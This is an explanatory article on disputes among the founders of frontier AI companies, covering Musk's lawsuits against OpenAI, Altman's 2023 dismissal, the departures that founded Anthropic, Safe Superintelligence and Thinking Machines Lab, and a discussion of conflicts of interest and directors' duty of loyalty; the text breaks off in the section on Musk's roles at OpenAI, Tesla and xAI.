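# Founder disputes and conflicts of interest among frontier AI companies, including Musk's litigation against OpenAI

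## The companies, the founders and the lawsuits between them

Frontier AI companies are the handful of firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Many of their leaders were colleagues before they became competitors, and some parted on bad terms. The best-known dispute is between Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, started a rival in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late. Other claims and counterclaims in that case remain open, as do three more suits against OpenAI, two by Musk's companies and one by Apple.

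### Who founded what

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Musk supplied early money (Infobae, *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI*, 2026). Altman came from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, Brockman had worked at the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever had worked at Google. According to TIME (2026), Musk got involved because he worried that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it. He gave up his board seat in February 2018, after the other founders rejected his proposal to fold OpenAI into Tesla.

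Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and Brockman its president. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. Two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when he returned. Both testified at the 2026 trial, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind, began as DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Musk was an early investor. Google bought the company in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, under Hassabis. The combined unit makes the Gemini models. Suleyman left before the merger to start his own company, and he has run Microsoft's AI division since 2024.

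Microsoft, which Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded in 1975, invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and far more later. It supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models and now owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit business. It also develops its own models, so it competes with a company it partly owns. Musk sued Microsoft along with OpenAI, alleging that it had helped OpenAI's leaders break their promises.

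Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. At OpenAI, Dario had led research and Daniela had led work on safety and policy. Anthropic's large investors include Google and Amazon, so Google's position towards Anthropic is much like Microsoft's towards OpenAI. Anthropic is not a party to any of the lawsuits described below.

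Two more OpenAI leaders started companies after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had been chief scientist and a member of that board, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence that June. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left a few months after him and launched Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. The people who joined her included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left for Anthropic months earlier.

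Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 xAI combined with X Corp, the company behind the social network X (formerly Twitter), which Musk also controlled. SpaceX then absorbed xAI, and by the time of the verdict the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described it as part of the rocket company. Press reports from September 2026 call the business SpaceXAI. In November a federal judge in Texas approved another name change, and the plaintiff in the suit before him became SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to Infobae's report on the new trial date. All three names refer to the same company.

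Some people have had ties to both OpenAI and Musk. Shivon Zilis, for example, sat on OpenAI's board, has helped run several of Musk's businesses and is the mother of four of his children. Musk later added her as a co-plaintiff in his federal suit against OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

### Nonprofit, capped-profit company, public benefit corporation

Much of the litigation depends on what kind of organisation OpenAI was at a given date. It has used three forms, which differ in who may profit and in what duties the directors owe, and to whom.

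A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody may take its surplus as a dividend, though it may charge for services, build up large reserves and pay its staff well. It must use its assets for the purpose stated in its founding documents. In return, it usually pays no tax on its income from that work, and in the United States donors can often deduct their gifts from their taxable income. OpenAI was solely a nonprofit from 2015 until 2019.

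"Capped-profit company" is OpenAI's own term for the business arm it set up in 2019, and no statute defines it. The nonprofit controlled the new company. Investors and employees could hold a financial interest in it, but their returns were capped, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their investment. The arrangement let OpenAI raise more capital than it had from donations while reserving, at least on paper, the largest gains for its charitable purpose.

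A public benefit corporation is in most respects an ordinary for-profit company. It has shareholders, can sell shares on a stock exchange, and has no legal limit on what investors may earn. But its charter names a public purpose, which the directors must weigh against the shareholders' financial interest, though they need not put it first. OpenAI wrote in its May 2025 plan that such a company "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission", as quoted in Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in October 2025. The nonprofit still exists and received about 26 percent of the new company. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start.

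### The lawsuits

The table lists the actions by filing date. Musk v. Altman is Musk's federal case against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. The Texas case is the antitrust suit by X Corp and xAI.

| Case | Court | Filed | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's state suit | California Superior Court, San Francisco | 29 February 2024 | Breach of OpenAI's founding agreement | Over; Musk withdrew it on 11 June 2024 |
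| Musk v. Altman | Federal court, Oakland, California | 5 August 2024 | Misuse of a charity and its assets, with antitrust claims held back for later | Musk lost the charity claims on 18 May 2026; the antitrust claims are open |
| OpenAI's counterclaims | Same case | 9 April 2025 | Unfair competition and interference by Musk | Open |
| Texas case | Federal court, Fort Worth, Texas | 25 August 2025 | Exclusive deal to put ChatGPT into iPhones | Apple left on 14 September 2026; trial against OpenAI due on 15 March 2027 |
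| xAI v. OpenAI | Federal court, San Francisco | September 2025 | Theft of trade secrets through hired staff | Dismissed on 15 June 2026; xAI has appealed |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Federal court, San Jose, California | 10 July 2026 | Theft of trade secrets on hardware through hired staff | Open; OpenAI has agreed not to use the disputed material for now |

Musk dropped the first suit less than four months after filing it. He gave no reason and did so the day before a scheduled hearing, as CryptoSlate's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI* noted at the time. The dismissal was "without prejudice", meaning he could sue again, and he did so in federal court eight weeks later.

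Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the federal case. In April 2025 she put the antitrust claims on hold and set an early trial date for the dispute over OpenAI's change of corporate form, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Only three of the dozens of claims went to trial a year later, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk alleged that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property only for its intended charitable purpose. He also alleged unjust enrichment, a gain that the law considers unfair to keep. The third claim accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust. The nine jurors sat as an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge may adopt or reject. They found that Musk had brought the first two claims too late, so the claim against Microsoft also failed. The judge adopted the verdict at once.

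The case continued after that point, although many reports treated it as finished. The most detailed account of what followed is Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a lawyers' commentary written after 10 August 2026 and based on the court's own documents. The second phase concerns the relationship between OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk and xAI object to limits on what OpenAI's investors may put into rival companies, to Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and to its exclusive role as supplier of computing power. They also allege false advertising. In an order of 10 June, Gonzalez Rogers doubted whether these claims could succeed, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but she found the earlier briefs too thin to decide the matter and asked for new ones.

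On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, as mediator. He will mediate the antitrust claims, the counterclaims and everything else without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). If the talks fail, Proctor is to become a special master, helping the judge manage the case, particularly the antitrust claims.

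Sources disagree on whether Musk has appealed the verdict. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that an appeal is already under way. Mondaq found no notice of appeal on file, and its account is better documented. A party can normally appeal only when the whole case is over, so on 19 May Musk asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims. She had not done so when Mondaq's commentary appeared. In late November, Infobae still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

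OpenAI has countersued Musk in the same case, accusing him of a harassment campaign that included a sham offer to buy its assets. Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss these counterclaims in August 2025 (Daily Journal, *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment*, 2025). Musk and xAI filed their formal answer on 10 August 2026, denying the main allegations.

xAI's own suit over trade secrets, meaning valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, did not get as far as a trial. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version in February 2026 and the next in June, this time "with prejudice", which bars xAI from filing the claims again; Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) records that she thought it futile to continue. In July xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for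 the western states. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

The Texas case began with two defendants, Apple and OpenAI. Musk's companies settled with Apple in September 2026 on unpublished terms. OpenAI told the court that it had taken no part in the talks and asked to see the agreement because the terms might bear on its defence, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. OpenAI has since asked Judge Mark Pittman to decide the remaining claims in its favour without a trial. On 17 November he moved the trial and all pretrial deadlines back by 60 days and warned both sides to expect at most three or four days in court.

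Apple v. OpenAI is a dispute over hired staff between two companies that have also been partners, through the iPhone deal at issue in Texas. The defendants include OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Yew Tan, who used to work at Apple, and io Products, a company that works with OpenAI on its first device. Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over its interview materials for former Apple employees but refused Apple quick access to the hardware research (Infobae, *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación*, 2026).

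At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple, and OpenAI promised not to use the disputed information during the case. He can enforce that promise, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. A few hours before the hearing, OpenAI had alleged that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. It asked for time to investigate and for permission to file counterclaims if Apple turned out to have the files or to have used them.

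## Why founding teams of AI companies have split

Founders of AI companies have fallen out over control, safety, money and research direction. Control means the power to make final decisions and to appoint or dismiss the others. Safety covers how much danger to accept from a system and how fast to build it. Money covers how the company pays for its computers and how much of the company each founder owns. Research direction covers what to build and how to run the laboratory. Most splits involve several of these, and people who later compete or go to court have reasons to emphasize some over others. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what concession would have kept the departing founder and what that founder did next.

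### Musk's break with OpenAI

Altman proposed a laboratory to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through the lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

Musk had doubts about OpenAI's legal form before its launch. When Altman described a nonprofit affiliated with Y Combinator that November, Musk answered that an ordinary company with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange, cites it to show that he questioned the nonprofit from the start. Musk's stated reason was narrower. He thought that giving people Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary would muddle their incentives. But according to KTVU's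 *Live updates* from the courthouse, Brockman testified that Musk also said at the time that a nonprofit alone would not work.

In 2017 the founders reconsidered whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit, because it needed more money. They had seen that a program OpenAI was training to play the video game Dota 2 improved with more computing power. On 12 July Sutskever told Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. He thought that less than $10 billion would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The next day, according to a text message from Brockman, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right now. In August the program beat the world's best players at a one-against-one version of the game, and Musk told the others that it was time for OpenAI's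 next step. Altman forwarded a term sheet on 31 August for a for-profit company under a nonprofit's supervision. Musk testified that he had read "just the headline", according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney, grilled on AI profits* (2026).

The founders broadly agreed that OpenAI needed a business arm but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the chief executive's post and the right to appoint most of the board. On 4 September Shivon Zilis, then the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, texted Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50 to 60 percent. Altman testified that Musk had first asked for 90 percent. OpenAI (2025) alleged in its counterclaims that Musk justified the demand by saying he needed $80 billion to build a colony on Mars. On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit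 corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies to serve as the new company.

At trial Musk answered that his control would have been temporary. He said he had at first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, and that new shareholders would have diluted this over time, as they had diluted his holding in Tesla to about 15 percent (AP's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026)). His email of 13 September 2017 partly supports this. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's counterclaims omit the words after "company". He expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably to 16, when he would have had a quarter of the influence, the least he was comfortable with.

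The same email undercuts the promise with a rule that a new director could join only if all but one of the sitting directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven indefinitely. OpenAI's lawyers maintained that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his majority, and the wording supports them.

Sutskever and Brockman had nearly accepted the terms, but a day later, on 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman to object that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he did not want such control, yet he insisted on being chief executive of the new company while also saying that he hated being one. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", and Sutskever argued that it was a bad idea to respond with a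 structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

Sutskever and Brockman were almost as critical of Altman in the email. They did not understand why the chief executive's title mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motive and how it connected to his political goals. Altman explained in court that he had been thinking of running for governor, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had kept them from pressing the point about control.

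Musk replied nine minutes later. He told them to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would not fund it until they had firmly committed to stay. He added that the earlier terms were no longer on the table. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Musk later based much of his case on this assurance. Musk had already stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million in May. Asked at trial why he had given $38 million when OpenAI had announced a commitment of up to $1 billion, he said he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017 (Los Angeles Times' *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI* (2026)).

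The reply appears to show Musk defending the nonprofit, but notes of a call earlier that month show him asking how OpenAI could move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that took the form of a company. His lawyers quoted the philanthropic part of that sentence in a court filing and left out the part about moving from a nonprofit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the longer passage, in which Musk also says that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. According to the same post, Zilis relayed new conditions from Musk in October. He would accept a commitment to the nonprofit if he got two more board seats and if Brockman and Sutskever promised to stay for a time and signed an agreement not to poach staff. They never agreed. This account of the October conditions relies on OpenAI's word.

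OpenAI's leaders in turn distrusted Musk. On 6 November Brockman wrote in his private notes that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that converting OpenAI to a for-profit without Musk would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its leaders privately considered removing Musk from the board, and says they held back for moral reasons. Musk's lawyers showed the jury another entry, from August, in which Brockman linked getting free of Musk with a personal fortune of $1 billion. Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion, testified that he had wanted fair compensation.

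Musk next proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, with an initial budget of $1 billion, according to OpenAI. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw no remedy except a major expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's own AI work, or perhaps both. Brockman testified that he disliked the plan because Musk meant to do the research in secret, since Tesla's shareholders would object. He also feared that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would absorb the project. Under cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether he had wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk said he was not sure what the lawyer meant by "attach".

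Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. The reason he gave then was that Tesla had its own AI work, so his two roles conflicted (Legum, 2026). He later testified that he had wanted to focus on his other companies, while OpenAI's lawyer suggested that he had quit because the other founders blocked him from taking control (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026). Altman said that Musk had lost faith that OpenAI could ever be a serious counterweight to DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These explanations are compatible. Musk thought OpenAI would fail as it was and could not get the power to change it, so he pursued the same ambition at a company he did run.

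This split was mainly over control, and the cost of computing forced a decision. If OpenAI's account of the October terms is right, every arrangement Musk proposed from September 2017 on would have increased his power. Research style also played some part. Altman testified that Musk expected researchers to keep showing results or be fired, which did not suit a laboratory where people need years to pursue an idea. He also said that morale rose when Musk left (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

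Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that he challenged Musk over safety at Musk's farewell meeting with the staff. According to Achiam, Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he worried about what someone else would do with it, and called Achiam a jackass for telling him that racing was unsafe. Brockman remembered Musk saying that he would not work on safety, because catching up mattered most and there was no point in the sheep dictating safety if the wolves did not. Both witnesses own valuable stakes in OpenAI, and Achiam's is worth more than $50 million.

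### Anthropic's founders leave

At the next staff meeting Achiam received a golden trophy shaped like a jackass, with an inscription urging him to remain one "for safety". He testified that it came from Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. The gift is minor evidence, but it shows where Amodei's sympathies lay nearly three years before he left.

Amodei resigned in December 2020, and seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic the following year. The parting was polite in public. Altman said their new project would probably involve less product development and more research. If so, the split was over research direction. In later interviews, Amodei denied that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI drove him out. He said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that safety work had to advance alongside them, and that he came to think it was unproductive to argue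 with someone else's vision from inside that person's company.

OpenAI's leaders shared Amodei's belief in computing power, so the disagreement must have been about the safety work and whether the people in charge could be relied on to do it. That is also a complaint about control, although Amodei's group did not try to take over OpenAI. The two sides never went to court, so nobody has cross-examined Amodei on his account, and there is no archive of emails to check it against.

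Anthropic's conduct partly supports him. In September 2023 the company published a policy requiring stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. But the group that had planned to do less product work now sells one of the most widely used AI products, and by May 2026 the company was planning to sell shares to the public (CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026)). In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would do little good while rivals carried on.

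### The dismissal of Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Sutskever had been considering removing him for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati, then chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. He took his concerns to the three independent directors: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They asked him for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. In its opening, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

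Sutskever described the memo under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He did not send Altman the memo, because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He used self-deleting email because he feared leaks. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy then asked Sutskever about his sources. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati, as had remarks about why Altman left Y Combinator and Brockman left Stripe, which Sutskever had not checked with anyone else. The memo also accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and did not know whether the safety review had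 taken place. He said that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the process had been rushed because the directors lacked experience.

In May 2026, Murati gave a first-hand account in recorded, sworn testimony. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that this was untrue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). This appears to be the episode in the memo, so a sworn witness now supports Sutskever's second-hand charge. It is still one episode, and Altman disputes the testimony that he was dishonest. He told the court that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about "misunderstandings".

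Toner gave broader reasons, testifying that the board dismissed Altman over a pattern in his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause. This was also a dispute about control, because directors cannot supervise a chief executive if they cannot rely on what he tells them. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever recalled as critical of OpenAI and full of praise for Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her removal from the board with Altman and at one point supported it, but weeks later he was working with her to remove Altman.

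The board lost the dispute within days. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he was sure at the time that it was not. Microsoft offered to take in Altman, Brockman and other staff, while the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had both loyalty and money as reasons to want him back. Asked whether he had worried about his own equity that weekend, Sutskever said no. He put its value in May 2026 at about $7 billion.

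The reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. It found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not been the cause, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the review out of the trial, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) largely granted his request. OpenAI's witnesses could tell the jury that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation.

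The finding most favourable to Altman has therefore faced less scrutiny than the testimony against him. Toner could accept its central point, because she also described a loss of trust. Its conclusion about safety is harder to reconcile with Murati's testimony, because she alleged that Altman said something untrue about a safety review.

### New companies, and new departures

Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after he left OpenAI. The founders said the company would have a single goal and a single product, a safe AI far more capable than any human, and short-term commercial pressure would not affect the work. Of the companies started by people who left OpenAI, this one is closest to what its founder had said he wanted. It still needed investors, who put in $1 billion within three months and valued the company at $32 billion the following spring.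 Gross left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

Murati's Thinking Machines Lab set out in February 2025 to build AI systems that people could understand and adapt to their own needs, and to publish much of its research. These aims differ from OpenAI's in research direction, but they show little of the alarm in her testimony. Investors put in $2 billion that summer, and Murati reportedly kept a deciding vote on the board. In January 2026 she announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI the same day, and the two companies gave different accounts of the reasons.

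xAI lost its founders faster still. Musk had started it with eleven others, and by February 2026 half of the founding twelve had gone. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to set up an investment firm that would back research on AI safety. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their exits within about a day of each other in February 2026, around the time when Musk was reorganising the company after its merger with SpaceX. He said that the reorganisation had required parting ways with some people, and more founders followed that spring. The farewells were warm in public, and there are no founders' emails or sworn testimony to set against them. Only Babuschkin's next step points towards safety, and he did not accuse xAI of neglecting it.

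### Was safety the real ground?

At trial Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). His messages from the time of the split do little to support this. Throughout 2018 he complained instead that OpenAI was losing to Google. That December he said its chance of mattering without a dramatic change was zero, and told its leaders to raise billions a year "immediately or forget it".

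Musk's later conduct does not help him much either. In 2023 he signed a public letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him in court whether he had disclosed that he was starting an AI company of his own. Musk also agreed, under Savitt's questioning, that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that this applied to xAI. When Savitt asked if he knew what a safety card was (a published report on a model's risks), Musk replied, "Why a card?" With the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers pointed out to Musk's lawyers that despite these risks he was building a company "in the exact same space" (AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company's evolution* (2026)). Musk defended himself by saying he had already founded a nonprofit for the purpose and the others had stolen it.

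A founder who starts a rival may still be sincere in his fears, because someone who thinks that dangerous AI is coming whatever he does may reasonably want to be among those who build it. Altman made that argument to Musk in 2015, Musk made it to his staff in 2018, and Anthropic's leaders used a version of it in 2026. But the argument can justify any departure and any degree of haste. Whether a company has given something up for safety is better evidence of sincerity. Safe Superintelligence did so when it put off selling products, and Anthropic did so while its promise to hold back was in force.

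The evidence on OpenAI itself is mixed. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined its board in 2024, testified that he had not seen the company put profit ahead of safety and that about 200 people there work on safety. Days earlier, a former safety employee and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman both suggested to the jury that the company was failing its mission (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

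Control and safety are also harder to separate in this industry than in others. If AGI is as powerful as these founders expect, who controls it is a safety question, and Sutskever and Brockman treated it as one in their September 2017 email. Eight years later, Sutskever was less hopeful that a better structure would settle who should control AGI. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of it will most likely be very good at handling power, and that the choice will be much like choosing between politicians.

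## What counts as a conflict of interest in an AI company

Each side in Musk v. Altman tried to show the jury that people on the other side had divided loyalties. Musk's lawyers asked about companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested, and OpenAI's lawyers asked about xAI and Shivon Zilis. People usually call such situations conflicts of interest, but they also use the term for ordinary competition or as a euphemism for corruption. A stricter definition is useful because someone can have a serious conflict of interest and still do nothing wrong.

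### Primary and secondary interests

Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, developed an influential definition of conflict of interest for doctors and medical researchers in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) and restated it in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009). The primary interest is the purpose of a professional role, which for a doctor is the patient's health. Secondary interests include money, promotion and favours to friends and family, and most of them are legitimate. A person has a conflict of interest when circumstances create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence their judgment about the primary one. The belief in that risk must be reasonable and based on experience of similar cases.

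A conflict of interest exists whether or not the person gives in to it. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether money influenced an executive's decision, and the executive may not know either, so the reassurance executives often give, that it never would, does not resolve the conflict. Judging the decision by its results does not help, because most of the people affected cannot do so and experts may be able to only after the damage is done.

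The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which draws on Thompson's work, distinguishes conflicts of interest from two related problems. A conflict of obligation arises when someone has two genuine duties, cannot fulfil both, and cannot say in advance which comes first. A conflict of commitment concerns time and effort. SpaceX described one in its prospectus, quoted by Moneywise, when it warned investors that Musk "does not devote his full time and attention" to the company.

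In an AI company, the primary interest depends on the legal form. A public benefit corporation has two to balance, its public purpose and its shareholders' returns, so a hard decision can look like a conflict of obligation even when a director also has money at stake. A director who owns a lot of stock gains personally when the decision favors shareholders. Under Delaware's statute, which governs both OpenAI's business and Anthropic, owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest when a director balances the two, but Thompson's definition has no such exemption.

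Rivalry alone is not a conflict of interest, because competitors owe one another no loyalty. xAI and Anthropic compete, yet SpaceX sells spare computing capacity to Anthropic, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its public share offering. Each bargains for itself and expects the other to do the same. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI raises a conflict of interest only where he, or someone close to him, also had a duty to OpenAI.

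Bias is an actual lean in someone's judgment, and it can exist without a secondary interest. An executive may overrate nuclear fusion because the idea excites him. A conflict of interest gives others a reason to expect bias but does not prove it. A breach of duty is the wrongful act itself. Thompson argues that once a secondary interest has distorted a decision, the offence is something other than a conflict of interest, such as negligence, abuse of power or bribery.

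He also objects to rules against "even the appearance of a conflict of interest", because every conflict is a matter of how things look to people who cannot see the motives. Contrasting apparent conflicts with actual ones suggests that nothing is wrong until someone proves corruption, and it invites accusations from people who do not know the facts. Rules can also be too strict. The Ash Center at Harvard, summarising work by Archon Fung and Thompson, gives the example of an economist who could not work on federal student loan policy because she had a student loan herself, like tens of millions of Americans.

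Conflicts also vary in severity. Thompson first asks how likely the secondary interest is to influence the decision, which depends on how large it is relative to the person's means, how long and close the tie has been, and how much discretion the person has. He then asks how much harm could follow and whether anyone independent can review the decision. A chief executive has wide discretion, so even a moderate stake in a supplier deserves attention.

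### The duty of loyalty

American company law covers much of the same conduct under the duty of loyalty, which requires directors and officers to put the company's interests ahead of their own in company business. A common way to breach it is self-dealing, where a director or officer stands on both sides of a transaction or gets a benefit from it that other shareholders do not. In Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, such a deal can still survive a legal challenge if properly informed directors or shareholders with no personal stake in it approved it, or if a court finds it fair.

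The duty also forbids directors and officers to take business opportunities that belong to the company. In the leading case, Charles Guth ran the candy company Loft and acquired Pepsi-Cola for himself, using Loft's money and staff. In 1939 Delaware's Supreme Court made him hand his Pepsi shares to Loft. Judges ask whether the company could have afforded the opportunity, whether the opportunity was in the company's line of business, and whether taking it conflicted with the officer's duties. Delaware has since allowed companies to give up their claim to such opportunities in advance.

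Thompson's definition applies earlier than any of this, before anyone has signed or taken anything, and the gap between it and the law has been growing. Delaware recently adopted a more rigid definition of a controlling shareholder and strengthened the presumption that directors can supervise independently. Bloomberg Law's *Ruling Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Power Shift* (2026) reported that the state's Supreme Court upheld the changes in February 2026.

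### Zilis on OpenAI's board

Zilis joined OpenAI's board in 2020, when she also worked at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Brockman learned of her personal tie to Musk only in 2022, when press reports named Musk as the father of her twins. According to KTVU's courtroom notes, Brockman testified that she told him she had become pregnant through IVF and that the relationship was "entirely platonic". Musk's lawyer later described it as "at times a romantic relationship", according to the pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

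Some directors then wanted her off the board. Altman and Brockman persuaded them that she could keep Musk's affairs separate from OpenAI's, and she stayed until he launched xAI in 2023. She would have had a conflict even without a romance, because a director who works for Musk has a reason to keep him happy. Having children with him made the tie much closer, and her colleagues could not take it into account until she disclosed it. The possible harm was smaller at first, since Musk's only competing AI work was at Tesla, but it grew sharply when he launched xAI.

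Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Zilis's relationship with Musk was "highly relevant" to her credibility and her role as a "conduit between Musk and OpenAI". The ruling determined what the jury could hear, but it does not establish that Zilis passed on anything she should have kept to herself.

### Musk between OpenAI, Tesla and xAI

While Musk co-chaired OpenAI's board with Altman, Tesla was hiring from the same small pool of researchers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left in June 2017 to lead Tesla's work on AI and computer vision for Autopilot. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer pointed to emails about moving more people from OpenAI to Tesla, which Musk wrote after he stopped his quarterly donations. Musk also asked an ally to stay active inside OpenAI to "keep info flowing".

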